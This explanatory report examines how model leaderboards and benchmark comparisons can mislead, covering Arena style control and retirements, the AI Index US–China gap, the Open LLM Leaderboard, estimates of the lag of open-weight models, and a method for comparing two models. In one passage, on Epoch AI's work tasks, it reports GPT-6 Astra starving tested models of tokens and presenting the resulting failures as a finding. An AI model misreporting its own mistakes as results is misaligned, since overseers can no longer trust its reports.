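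The style-control correction can also vary between snapshots, since each new fit can produce new coefficients. Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents train assistants from the same base model, then asked people to vote on the results in two rounds. The coefficient for length was 0.169 in the first round and 0.394 in the second, equivalent to about 29 and 68 points. The intervals overlap and the agents had retrained their models between rounds, so this does not establish that voters' tastes changed. Style control also narrowed the gap between the top two models in the first round. NVIDIA's own version of the model led the best agent-trained one by 21 points without style control and by 1 point with it.

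A style-controlled score may not be a better measure of ability. LMSYS warned that length can correlate with quality, as when a model explains its reasoning step by step, and that a correction based on ordinary votes can't separate the two. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) found that controlling for formatting in the French arena compar:IA lowered the ranking's correlation with all seven capability benchmarks examined. In a comparison across dates, using the same style-control setting for both scores matters more than which setting is used.

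### Models retired from voting

Arena stops showing older models to voters but keeps counting the votes they have already received. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost disappeared from battles by spring 2025, while Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. The share that had almost disappeared was about 88% for open-weight models, 89% for those with open-source licences and 80% for proprietary ones. Part of the difference may be due to the models' age and strength, because Arena's rules allowed it to retire models that newer or cheaper ones had overtaken.

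Retiring models can distort the ranking if prompts change over time, because the retired models were judged on a different mix of prompts from the new ones. The Bradley-Terry model can still place a retired model relative to a new one through opponents they have in common, but this is only reliable if voters keep asking the same kinds of question.

Singh and colleagues simulated the effect of retiring a model, using four models and two types of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first type but only 20% of the time on the second, which is equivalent to a lead of 382 Arena points on the first and a deficit of 241 on the second. The simulation began with mostly the first type and moved towards the second. D retired halfway through, so its record consisted mainly of tasks on which B beat it easily. A and D ranked lower, and B and C higher, than in a run where D stayed. D's retirement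 affected even the models that were still collecting votes, because all the scores are fitted together. Real models rarely reverse places so sharply, so the simulation shows how retirement can distort a ranking but can't be used to estimate the size of the effect on Arena.

Retiring models could also break the network of comparisons that the Bradley-Terry method needs, either because two groups of models never meet or because one group wins every battle between them. In another simulation, with seven models and 2,000 battles, restricting which models could be paired put the four weakest in the wrong order. Singh and colleagues did not show that Arena's real network had split. Out-of-date scores seem the more likely problem, since a split would require keeping new models out of battles with nearly all the established ones.

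In its 2025 reply, LMArena promised to explain more clearly how it retired models and to mark the ones it had retired. In its April 2026 policy, Arena commits to publicly listing every model retired from battles. Example grounds for retirement are that the public can no longer use the model, a newer one has appeared in the same series, or several developers offer cheaper and strictly better models. The earlier policy that Singh and colleagues quoted had numerical thresholds, including a minimum of 3,000 votes, but they found its wording too ambiguous to check. Readers can now see which models Arena has retired, but they have less information for predicting future retirements.

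Arena's reweighting can correct for a model having few votes, but not for a retired model never having received some types of prompt. An analyst could limit this problem by refitting the scores using only votes from a period when both models being compared were active.

### Whose release came last

In November 2024, Google led Arena from the 14th to the 20th, and OpenAI then led only until the 21st, so a claim about which company led was out of date within a week.

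When two developers alternate releases, the date of a snapshot can change which one ranks higher. In an invented example, developers A and B each improve their best internal model by 10 points a month, and A's is always 10 points ahead of B's. Each releases its best model every six months, A on 1 January and 1 July and B on 1 April and 1 October. A's January model scores 1,400, B's April model 1,420, A's July model 1,460 and B's October model 1,480.

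| Date of reading | A's best released model | B's best released model | Leader | Time since the leader overtook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 July | 1,460 | 1,420 | A, by 40 points | 1 day |
| 30 September | 1,460 | 1,420 | A, by 40 points | 3 months |
| 2 October | 1,460 | 1,480 | B, by 20 points | 1 day |
| 31 December | 1,460 | 1,480 | B, by 20 points | 3 months |

The table does not show A's true lead of 10 points on any of these dates. From July to September the lead it shows is four times too large, and from October to December it wrongly ranks B ahead. B's lag in months also depends on how lag is defined. If it is the time since A overtook B, it grows from one day to three months over the summer, although neither developer releases anything. If it is the gap in points divided by the usual rate of progress, B is four months behind all summer and two months ahead from October. Estimates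 of how far open-weight models trail closed ones also depend on the definition and date chosen.

Developers can also choose when to draw attention to a ranking. In this example, each company could accurately announce a new lead each time it released a model.

### The AI Index on the United States and China

The AI Index, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), has used Arena scores to measure the gap between the best American and Chinese models. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) describes the gap as closing. The Decoder's *AI Index 2025 documents continued growth in AI capabilities and adoption* reproduces the final scores from that report's chart, and Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance* gives the gaps at the beginning and end. The later figures come from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The last column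 converts each gap into the American model's expected win rate.

| Snapshot | Edition | Top US score | Top Chinese score | Gap | Expected US win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2025 | not given | not given | 103 | 64% |
| February 2025 | 2025 | 1,385 | 1,362 | 23 | 53% |
| February 2025 | 2026 | 1,405 | 1,400 | 5 | 51% |
| March 2026 | 2026 | 1,503 | 1,464 | 39 | 56% |

The two editions give different gaps for the same month. The 2026 edition used a history of style-controlled scores exported in March 2026. The 2025 edition appeared before style control became the default, so it probably used scores without it. The two may also have used scores from different days in February.

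A reader who compared the latest figure from each edition would conclude that the gap had grown from 23 points to 39. Within the 2026 edition, it grew from 5 to 39, an increase more than twice as large. The same mistake would exaggerate China's progress, since the top Chinese score rose by 102 points between the two editions but by only 64 within the later one.

Release dates also complicate the comparison. DeepSeek released R1, the top Chinese model of February 2025, on 20 January. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, and the Hugging Face copy of the leaderboard from around April lists it at 1,440 points, 55 more than the American leader in the 2025 edition. The February reading therefore fell between a major Chinese release and a major American one, much like the 2 October reading in the invented example. The timing was more even in March 2026, because Arena had added the American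 leader, Claude Opus 4.6, on 6 February and the Chinese leader, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, on 15 February. The 39-point gap in March 2026 is therefore the better guide to the two countries' relative position, though it is only one reading.

The 2026 edition says DeepSeek briefly "matched and surpassed" the top American systems in February 2025, although the edition's own figures show R1 five points behind, a gap small enough that noise could easily reverse it.

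A second headline figure also seems to depend on R1. The 2025 edition put the gap between closed and open-weight models at 1.70% in February 2025. That is also about 23 points, probably because R1 was both the best Chinese model and the best open-weight one. The 2026 edition puts the closed models' lead at just 7 points in August 2024, after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July and before OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September.

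The percentages in both editions are hard to interpret because each is the gap divided by the trailing model's score, and Arena's scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would cut the March 2026 gap from 2.7% to 1.6%, but it would not change the gap in points or the win rate that gap implies.

### Choosing dates for a comparison

The simplest remedy is to take both scores from one snapshot, which removes any drift between dates. This is the right comparison for somebody choosing a model that day, but it is less suitable for judging developers because the result still depends on whose release came last. In the invented example, A leads by 40 points or B leads by 20, depending on which shared date is used.

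Another option is to compare models at the same age, such as 30 days after release, when both have had time to collect votes and lose any preliminary label. In the example, B's October model at the end of October would lead A's July model at the end of July by 20 points. But B had three more months to work on its model, which is worth 30 points at the usual rate of progress. Subtracting those points gives A its true lead of 10. This calculation requires a good estimate of the rate of progress, and it uses two snapshots, so drift becomes a problem again. A model's age can also be ambiguous. Arena restarted some of Claude Fable 5's scores three weeks after launch, so its age could count from either date.

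Averaging a series of readings avoids having to choose a single date, which could favour either developer. In the example, A leads by 40 points for three months and trails by 20 for the next three, so its average lead is 10 points, which is correct. The average works because both developers release equally often. If B released only once a year, its best public model would be six months old on average instead of three, and A's average lead would rise to 40 points. The additional 30 points would be a real difference for users, who can use only released models, but the average would understate what B could build.

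Arena has released the full history of its published leaderboards, with the publication date of each entry, which makes it easier to construct a series of snapshots. For text, images, search and documents, the history includes versions with and without style control. A change of method can still look like a change in the models. If the scores of many models that Arena had already retired jump on the same day, a change of method is the most likely cause.

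The style-controlled chart in the 2026 AI Index needs similar care because it begins in May 2023, 15 months before LMSYS introduced style control. Its early scores must have been calculated later or taken from the uncontrolled leaderboard.

The public data can also lag behind the website. In a discussion titled *Text style control is out of sync*, the user andreferretti pointed out that Gemini 3.5 Flash was in Arena's top ten but missing from the dataset, and an Arena employee updated the dataset by hand. Operators also overwrite live pages, which removes earlier rankings. *What Wins a Vote?* used ranks from the compar:IA website on 27 July 2026, and the page has since changed. The researchers kept the matched scores and a digital fingerprint of the original data but not the data itself, so outsiders can no longer rebuild that day's table in full.

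## Comparing public Hugging Face checkpoints with closed models

Anyone who has saved a model's weights can test the same model again years later, even if the leaderboard has changed. Many studies therefore use only checkpoints from Hugging Face, often those on its Open LLM Leaderboard. Yang and Chen checked 394 rank claims from that leaderboard. How much such studies reveal about closed models depends on which checkpoints they include and how far those checkpoints trail the leading closed models.

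### Who was on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face started the leaderboard in 2023 after its staff found it nearly impossible to reproduce published results. Developers often gave scores without code or used prompts that favoured their own models, according to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. The leaderboard ran every model on the same questions, in the same order, with the same version of the test software.

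Users chose most of the entries. They could submit any model that worked with a stable release of transformers, Hugging Face's standard software for running models, and some submitted many variants at once. The first edition evaluated about 7,400 models in a year, and the total for both editions was over 11,000, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals*. Many entries had few users. Several, including some near the top, came from more than 20 successive rounds of fine-tuning or merging, which combines the weights of existing models.

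Entries that descend from the same base model are not independent evidence. Users labelled their own merges, and in the discussion *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard* a developer complained that some models in the top 50 lacked the label. That makes it hard to count how many entries shared a base model. The effect on a study can be large. If n models fall into families of m, and results within a family have a correlation of ρ, an average over all of them is about as precise as an average over

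n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

unrelated models. With 4,000 entries in families of 40 and a correlation of 0.5, that is 195.

### Flags, corrections and retirement

Merging also spread contamination. In early 2024, other users used Turdus, a model whose author acknowledged that it was contaminated, in their merges. According to the thread *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, every 7-billion-parameter model with a higher average than NeuralBeagle14-7B at the time appeared to be contaminated.

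Hugging Face flagged contaminated models by hand after users reported them. In *Dataset for models confirmed to have training data contaminated with evaluation data*, staff rejected automatic flagging because people could use it against a competitor's model. Manual flagging relied on users noticing a problem or authors admitting one, so the absence of a flag was weak evidence that a model was clean.

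In June 2024, Hugging Face replaced all six benchmarks on its leaderboard. The old ones had become too easy, and some fine-tuning datasets included GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The old software had also treated a colon as the end of a GSM8K answer, which cut off wordy answers and gave some capable models a score of zero.

The new edition changed how it averaged scores as well. It rescaled each one so that random guessing earned 0 and a perfect result 100:

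rescaled score = 100 × (raw score − chance) / (100 − chance)

Hugging Face gives an example with two tests, one with written answers and one with two options per question. Model A scores 0 and 52, and model B scores 10 and 40, so A has the higher raw average, 26 to 25. After rescaling, A's 52 becomes 4 and B's 40 becomes 0, so B has the higher average, 5 to 2.

Running every model the same way did not guarantee correct scores. Hugging Face re-evaluated 3,751 submissions in February 2025 because its software had rejected correct mathematics answers over their formatting. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that the average score on the mathematics test rose by 4.66 points and that some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking.

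The leaderboard closed the following month. In the announcement, burtenshaw of Hugging Face pointed users to leaderboards run by other groups and said it was more sustainable to "share the load" than to rely on one company to evaluate every model. Some users objected that they could no longer compare their own models with official figures.

A decentralised system followed in February 2026. Under Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026), a benchmark's page can host a leaderboard that collects scores from the models' own pages. Anyone can propose a result, and a badge marks those that Hugging Face has verified as reproducible. This covers more benchmarks than one team could run, but unverified scores may come from different harnesses, an inconsistency the old leaderboard was designed to prevent.

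### What downloadable models can and cannot stand in for

With downloadable models, a researcher can keep private questions on local machines, read the probabilities a model assigns to text, and rerun every model after correcting a scoring error. A closed model may have changed or disappeared by the time someone finds the error.

The main limitation of studying public checkpoints is that the best models are closed. The best open-weight models are expensive to run. For example, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used data-centre chips to serve GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Many studies therefore use much smaller models, and effects such as memorisation depend on model size. A downloaded checkpoint also lacks the filters, tools and fallback models that are part of many closed services, so studying one cannot show how these affect a score.

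### Giving every model the same practice

Researchers can also train open-weight models further before comparing them. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) did this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* to study training on the test task, in which a developer uses knowledge of the kind of test to shape training. For example, the developer might add multiple-choice questions to the pretraining data or choose data that raises benchmark scores. This differs from contamination because the test questions themselves need not appear in the training data. The researchers regard it as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but it can make one model look more capable than another that has had less of this training.

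They tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. Base models have had pretraining but no later training as assistants. The researchers divided them into models trained before and after November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention such practices, and fitted

accuracy = chance + α·max(0, log C − c) + θ·N

Here C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the point at which models start to beat chance, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is therefore the newer models' average lead at equal computing power.

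The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' lead almost disappeared:

| Benchmark | Lead before the shared training | Lead after it |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |

Two further experiments support the explanation. The first used only older models and compared the originals with copies trained on the practice data. The copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, similar to the gap between newer and older models. Training both groups further removed the difference.

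The second experiment changed the format of the questions. ARC and HellaSwag, which test school science and common sense, are normally scored by which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation, without listing the options. In that format, newer and older models scored within about a point of each other. When the researchers listed the options, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. On MMLU without listed options, they had almost no lead. Memorised questions would not easily explain this pattern, because the questions stayed the same and the newer models had mostly become better at multiple choice.

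Rankings of model families also changed. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 was clearly ahead of Meta's Llama 2 and the Pythia research models before the shared training, but not after it. The researchers estimate that the adjustment reduced apparent progress since November 2023, measured per unit of computing power, by a factor of about six.

The adjusted scores show what models can do after specialised training, not which model is better overall. That suits a researcher comparing pretraining methods, but someone choosing a finished assistant benefits from the practice its developer has already given it. Measuring progress at equal training computation also leaves out other gains, such as lower running costs. Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B after a similar amount of training computation, and it is much cheaper to run because it has about a ninth of the parameters.

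These results are for models from before long reasoning became common. The paper extends them to 36 chat and instruction-tuned models and to five of the six benchmarks in the leaderboard's second edition. Spiesberger and colleagues' 2026 experiments on MuSR confirm that practice can raise scores on unseen questions, but they don't show how much of the difference between current models comes from practice.

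Nobody can apply the adjustment to a closed model without its developer's help. The tester needs the weights, or a fine-tuning service that accepts the tester's data and settings. Developers rarely offer such a service for their best models, and one that starts from the finished assistant gives no access to the base model. Testers can apply the adjustment to open-weight models, though it is still expensive for the largest ones.

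### Estimates of the lag

Testers can't equalise practice across open-weight and closed models, so most comparisons take the scores as they are and convert the gap into time. The usual method is to find the date when a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from that date to the open-weight model's release. By this count, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind.

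A spring 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks set score thresholds on each one, usually every 5 percentage points, and measured how long after the first closed model an open-weight model crossed each threshold. About 110 crossings passed its checks for missing models. Open-weight models lagged by 8 to 10 months on the eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on the nine public ones.

Other estimates start from a combined index. Epoch AI averages the gap on its Capabilities Index over several months. CAISI (2026) fits a capability score to results on individual tasks, then compares trends for the leading American and Chinese models. It groups models by country, but the leading Chinese model it tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was also open-weight. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2 overall, which came out about six months earlier, and with Claude Opus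 4.6 on cybersecurity, which came out about four months earlier.

Several estimates of open-weight models' lag each cover one kind of work. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares success rates on hacking tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* describes a separate cybersecurity index from Epoch AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the research group METR on how long a task models can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. Dborin's *Prediction* (2026) averages the lag over 18 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis.

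| Date | Source | Open-weight models | Benchmarks and method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Leading models | Capabilities Index, average | 3 months |
| Spring 2026 | 17-benchmark analysis | Leading models | 8 private tests, score thresholds | 8–10 months |
| Spring 2026 | 17-benchmark analysis | Leading models | 9 public tests, score thresholds | 4–6 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16 public and private tests, fitted capability | About 8 months |
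| May 2026 | DeepSeek's figures, as read by CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests chosen by DeepSeek, nearest models | About 2 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Leading models since January | Capabilities Index, average | 4 months |
| June 2026 | Dborin | Leading models | 18 tests, average lag | Just under 5 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 15 tests, nearest model | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity tests, nearest model | About 4 months |
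| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Leading models | METR task lengths, fitted trend | 4.4 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Leading models | IKEA assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity index | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days |
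| December 2026 | Raschka | Amazon Ergo | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 177 days |

The rows do not form a trend, because the tests and methods differ. Even a single index can mislead over a long period. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against using one fixed set of benchmarks because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. In June, Dborin extrapolated the trend on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that open models' lag behind closed models would reach zero around 3 December 2026, but doubted the result because the average over 18 benchmarks was flat. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of three months on a related index.

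### Two months or eight for DeepSeek V4 Pro

The widest disagreement about a single model concerns DeepSeek V4 Pro. By DeepSeek's figures, it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. CAISI judged it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI's own runs show where the difference arises:

| Benchmark | Subject | Access | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
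|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | Public | 74% | 79% |
| FrontierScience | Science | Public | 74% | 72% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | Public | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 97% | 92% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Public | 96% | 95% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 96% | 94% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | Public | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench | Software | Private | 44% | 60% |
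| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Semi-private | 46% | 63% |

DeepSeek's model was ahead by an average of 0.7 points on the first six tests and behind by an average of 16 points on the last three. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA Diamond. The disagreement therefore seems to come mostly from the choice of benchmarks, and there is little sign that DeepSeek misreported its scores.

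The weights also affect the scores. CAISI gives its five subject areas equal weight and divides each area's weight equally among its benchmarks. If the fit used only these nine tests, the last three would carry half the total weight. CAISI's scores were 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 999 for Claude Opus 4.6, on a scale where 200 points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. Claude should therefore solve about three quarters of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves 97% of the time, Claude's success rate should be only about 2 percentage points higher, so the gap would hardly show on the easier mathematics tests.

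### Possible reasons for the spread

Contamination and tuning to known tests could make open-weight models look closer to closed models on public benchmarks, but only if they raise open-weight models' scores more than closed models' scores. Signs that open-weight models saw test data would not be enough to show this, because closed models have also memorised parts of SWE-bench Verified.

CAISI's two software tests show how hard this is to establish. PortBench asks a model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, while SWE-bench Verified asks for a bug fix. CAISI reports these gaps between GLM-5.2 and two closed models:

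| Closed model | Lead on SWE-bench Verified | Lead on PortBench | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.7 points | 36.3 points | 30.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.8 points | 19.0 points | 7.2 points |

The standard error of each difference is about 6 points if the errors are independent. GPT-5.5's lead is clearly larger on the private test, but Claude's may not be. If GLM-5.2's exposure to SWE-bench Verified were the whole explanation, both closed models should show the same difference. The closed models must also differ from each other in exposure, practice, or how well they suit the two kinds of task.

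Subject matter is a serious alternative explanation for the 17-benchmark result too. The analysis found its largest lag in reasoning, but all three of its reasoning benchmarks were private, so the effects of subject and secrecy can't be separated. Cybersecurity allows a partial check, because CAISI's two current cybersecurity benchmarks are public, while AISI used its own suite of 70 tasks. Both evaluations put GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older. AISI found a lag of nearly seven months when models had to carry out a long attack on a simulated network. In cybersecurity, the length of the task seems to have mattered more than who wrote it.

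Public and private tests also tend to have different evaluators. Only three of the nine public benchmarks in the 17-benchmark analysis had one independent group run every model under comparable conditions. Several others used scores that developers reported or submitted. Developers can pick favourable settings for their own runs, so part of the public-private difference may come from who ran the test.

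Host settings could widen the lag on private tests. Testers often avoid sending private questions to Chinese developers and use other hosting companies, whose endpoints may perform slightly worse. CAISI avoided this problem by running the downloaded weights on its own servers, and still found a lag of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It checked its results against the developer's GPQA score, but that check might not reveal a fault in long tasks with tools. Settings can matter even on short questions. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without its developer's recommended prompt.

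Every estimate of the lag depends on the snapshot date. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind closed models when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. As in the earlier example of two developers who alternate releases, the lag grew even though neither Kimi nor Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model it matched, had changed.

Small errors in a score can also cause large errors in the estimated lag between public and closed models, because closed models come out at irregular intervals. Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). The lag is five months if measured from Gemini's release and more than eight if measured from GPT-5's. Kimi's 95% interval, from 148.4 to 159.3, includes both models' scores. Averaging over many models or fitting a trend reduces this problem, but a lag based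 on one pair of models should have a wide margin of error.

### Objections to CAISI's tests

CAISI says it committed to its full set of benchmarks before seeing the results, in answer to the objection that it could have picked ones on which Chinese models do badly. That protects the eight-month estimate against selection after the fact, but the set could still have favored American models from the start. The chart that CAISI placed beside DeepSeek's figures shows only benchmarks on which DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged, and CAISI's answer doesn't address that selection.

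CAISI changed its set of benchmarks between the two reports. ARC-AGI-2, where DeepSeek's model had trailed Claude by 17 points, is not among the 15 benchmarks behind the overall result for GLM-5.2. CAISI also added ExploitBench, a hacking test on which GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38%. These changes do not suggest a consistent bias, since both tests showed wide gaps, but they make the fall in the estimated lag from eight months to six weak evidence that Chinese models were catching up.

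A second objection concerns CAISI's independence. It is part of a government that competes with China in AI, and outsiders can't inspect or run PortBench. This could bias its results in either direction, since a government might want to show that its own companies lead or that a rival is dangerously close. CAISI has published findings that favour Chinese models. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks and judged GLM-5.2 probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models.

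Outside evidence supports part of CAISI's work. The British institute's agreement on GLM-5.2 is useful because the institute used different tasks, but it tested only cybersecurity, and the UK is an American ally. The 17-benchmark analysis also found a lag of about eight months or more on private tests run by other groups. Neither can confirm the PortBench scores. CAISI said in May that it planned to publish a detailed description of PortBench, which would let outsiders judge the test's design but not the results.

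The closed models in the GLM-5.2 report also differ from the ones people can use. CAISI ran the capability tests on versions of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview with system-level safeguards turned off. This suits a test of underlying capability, but users could get refusals on the same tasks, so the gap between GLM-5.2 and the closed models available to them may be smaller.

### What a public-private gap can prove

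The comparison involves two differences:

excess gap = (closed − open-weight score on private tests) − (closed − open-weight score on public tests)

If the gap between open-weight and closed models is reliably larger on private tests than on public ones, public scores understate the gap for anyone whose work resembles the private tests, whatever the cause. The larger gap doesn't show that open-weight developers trained on test questions, because the public and private tests may also differ in subject, difficulty, evaluator or host. An average over many models also doesn't show what any one developer did.

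In a better design, researchers would write one large pool of tasks, publish a random half and keep the rest private. The same tester would run every model on both halves in the same way. Because the split would be random, it would be good evidence that exposure had helped open-weight models more if, among models trained after publication, they consistently gained more than closed models on the public half relative to the private half.

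This design could still miss part of the effect. If practice on the public half raised an open-weight model's scores equally on both halves, as happened with MuSR, the excess gap would not change.

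## How to compare two models with these effects in view

Most people who compare two models can't commission a large new benchmark and publish a random half of it. They can still get a useful answer from existing tests if they work in this order:

1. State the question.
2. Fix the date and the rule for choosing checkpoints.
3. Record each model's version, endpoint, reasoning effort and harness.
4. Choose the tests, including at least one that is held-out or newer than both models.
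5. Run both models on the same tasks and calculate an interval for the difference.
6. Allow for selection.
7. Report how the verdict changes under other reasonable choices.

Choosing the date, version and test before looking at the scores matters because an analyst who has seen the scores can favour one model through these choices, even without meaning to.

### Before looking at the scores

"Which model is better?" can mean several things, and each meaning calls for a different comparison:

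| Question | Checkpoints | Settings | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which system is best to use now? | The newest versions the user can get | The user's own, with filters and fallback models | Today |
| Which model has more underlying capability? | One named checkpoint of each | The same harness and budget, without filters if possible | One shared date |
| Which developer is progressing faster? | Every major release | The same throughout | Several, at regular intervals |

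A buyer may also care about cost. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) found that the two models had the same price per token, but one cost twice as much as the other for the same task. Comparing models at equal spending could therefore give a different result from comparing them at maximum effort.

Measuring how much a model helps people requires a test with human participants. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of those with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one model had better users, but a single task can't show whether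 the speed-up would be similar on other work.

Both models' scores should come from the same date, because published scores change even when the models do not. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index by 166 to 164. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the scores were 169 and 166 by late October 2026. Comparing Fable's October score with Astra's earlier one would have shown a tie. Le Recul describes a worse case, in which comparison articles reported that Fable 5.1 had beaten GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 on another index. Those scores came from an outdated version of the index, and on the current version both models had 53.

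A checkpoint rule should be specific enough for a stranger to apply, such as "the newest version open to any paying customer on 1 December, at its default effort". The record of settings should be equally specific. OpenAI gives a good example in its launch material for GPT-6 Astra. It reports testing every developer's models for unintended harm during computer use in one generic harness, without protections that its own products normally include. Readers can therefore tell that the result compares models rather than the products people use.

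### Choosing tests and measuring the difference

A fresh test limits contamination, but it may differ in difficulty from the test it replaces. Epoch AI had this problem with Slay the Spire, a nearly decade-old strategy video game that models know a lot about. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs at the game's hardest setting and 35% at the hardest setting of its 2026 sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, and top human players win an estimated 95% of runs there, compared with 85% in the original. If the easier setting had helped Astra as much as it helps people, measured in log-odds, Astra would have won about 41%. Weaker knowledge of the new game could explain the six-point shortfall, but the human figures are too rough to establish that.

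Once both models have attempted the same n tasks, the analyst subtracts one model's score from the other's on each task. If the average difference is d and the standard deviation of the differences is s, the 95% interval is

d ± t × s/√n

where t is about 2 for large tests and somewhat more for small ones. The same quantities give the number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of size δ:

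n = (2.8 × s/δ)²

If tasks are graded pass or fail and the two models get different results on a fifth of them, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 630 tasks, and detecting a 2-point gap takes about 3,900. An analyst who does this calculation first can avoid running a test that is too small to answer the question.

An interval on the difference between two models' scores is a better basis for comparison than a separate interval for each score. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, a vendor's leaderboard of professional tasks, lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% ± 4.7 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 68.6% ± 4.9 for work as an agent. These intervals overlap, but if they are 95% intervals with independent errors, the difference is 6.9 ± 6.8 points, which just excludes zero. Using task-by-task results would probably narrow the interval on the difference.

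That calculation does not correct for the winner's curse, even though Sonnet 5.5 was in first place. The analyst's own choices can also introduce selection effects. If an analyst compares two equally good models in five subject areas, with independent errors, there is a 23% chance that at least one area will show a "significant" difference at the 5% level. An analyst who wants to report the largest of the five gaps should require significance at the 1% level, or name the area of interest in advance.

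### Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

In November 2026, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Graders compared the output by hand with the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, and no model met it on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

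The index estimates general capability from many benchmarks, while the work tasks measure how well a model does one organisation's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which covers an October round of the same evaluation, explains that a score is the share of items met on a rubric listing the requirements a human employee's work would have to satisfy. Some items are much easier than others. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models. A mistake like that can ruin an experiment even if it makes the model fail only a few rubric items. A lead of 17 points therefore doesn't mean that Fable 5.2 saves 17% more human labour.

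The October round had 11 tasks in five areas, from graphic design to research planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task without human help. If the November round also had 11 tasks, the uncertainty in Fable 5.2's lead depends on how much the gap varied from task to task. The 95% interval would run from 4 to 30 points if the standard deviation were 20 points, and from −3 to 37 if it were 30, in which case chance could explain the whole gap. These intervals cover only the choice of tasks and the luck of each attempt, and different graders might have scored the same work differently.

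Selection is a smaller problem here, at least for a reader who picked these two models because they topped the index. Choosing them that way did not favour either model on the work tasks. A reader who searched all 15 pairs among the six models for a striking gap would need to allow for that search.

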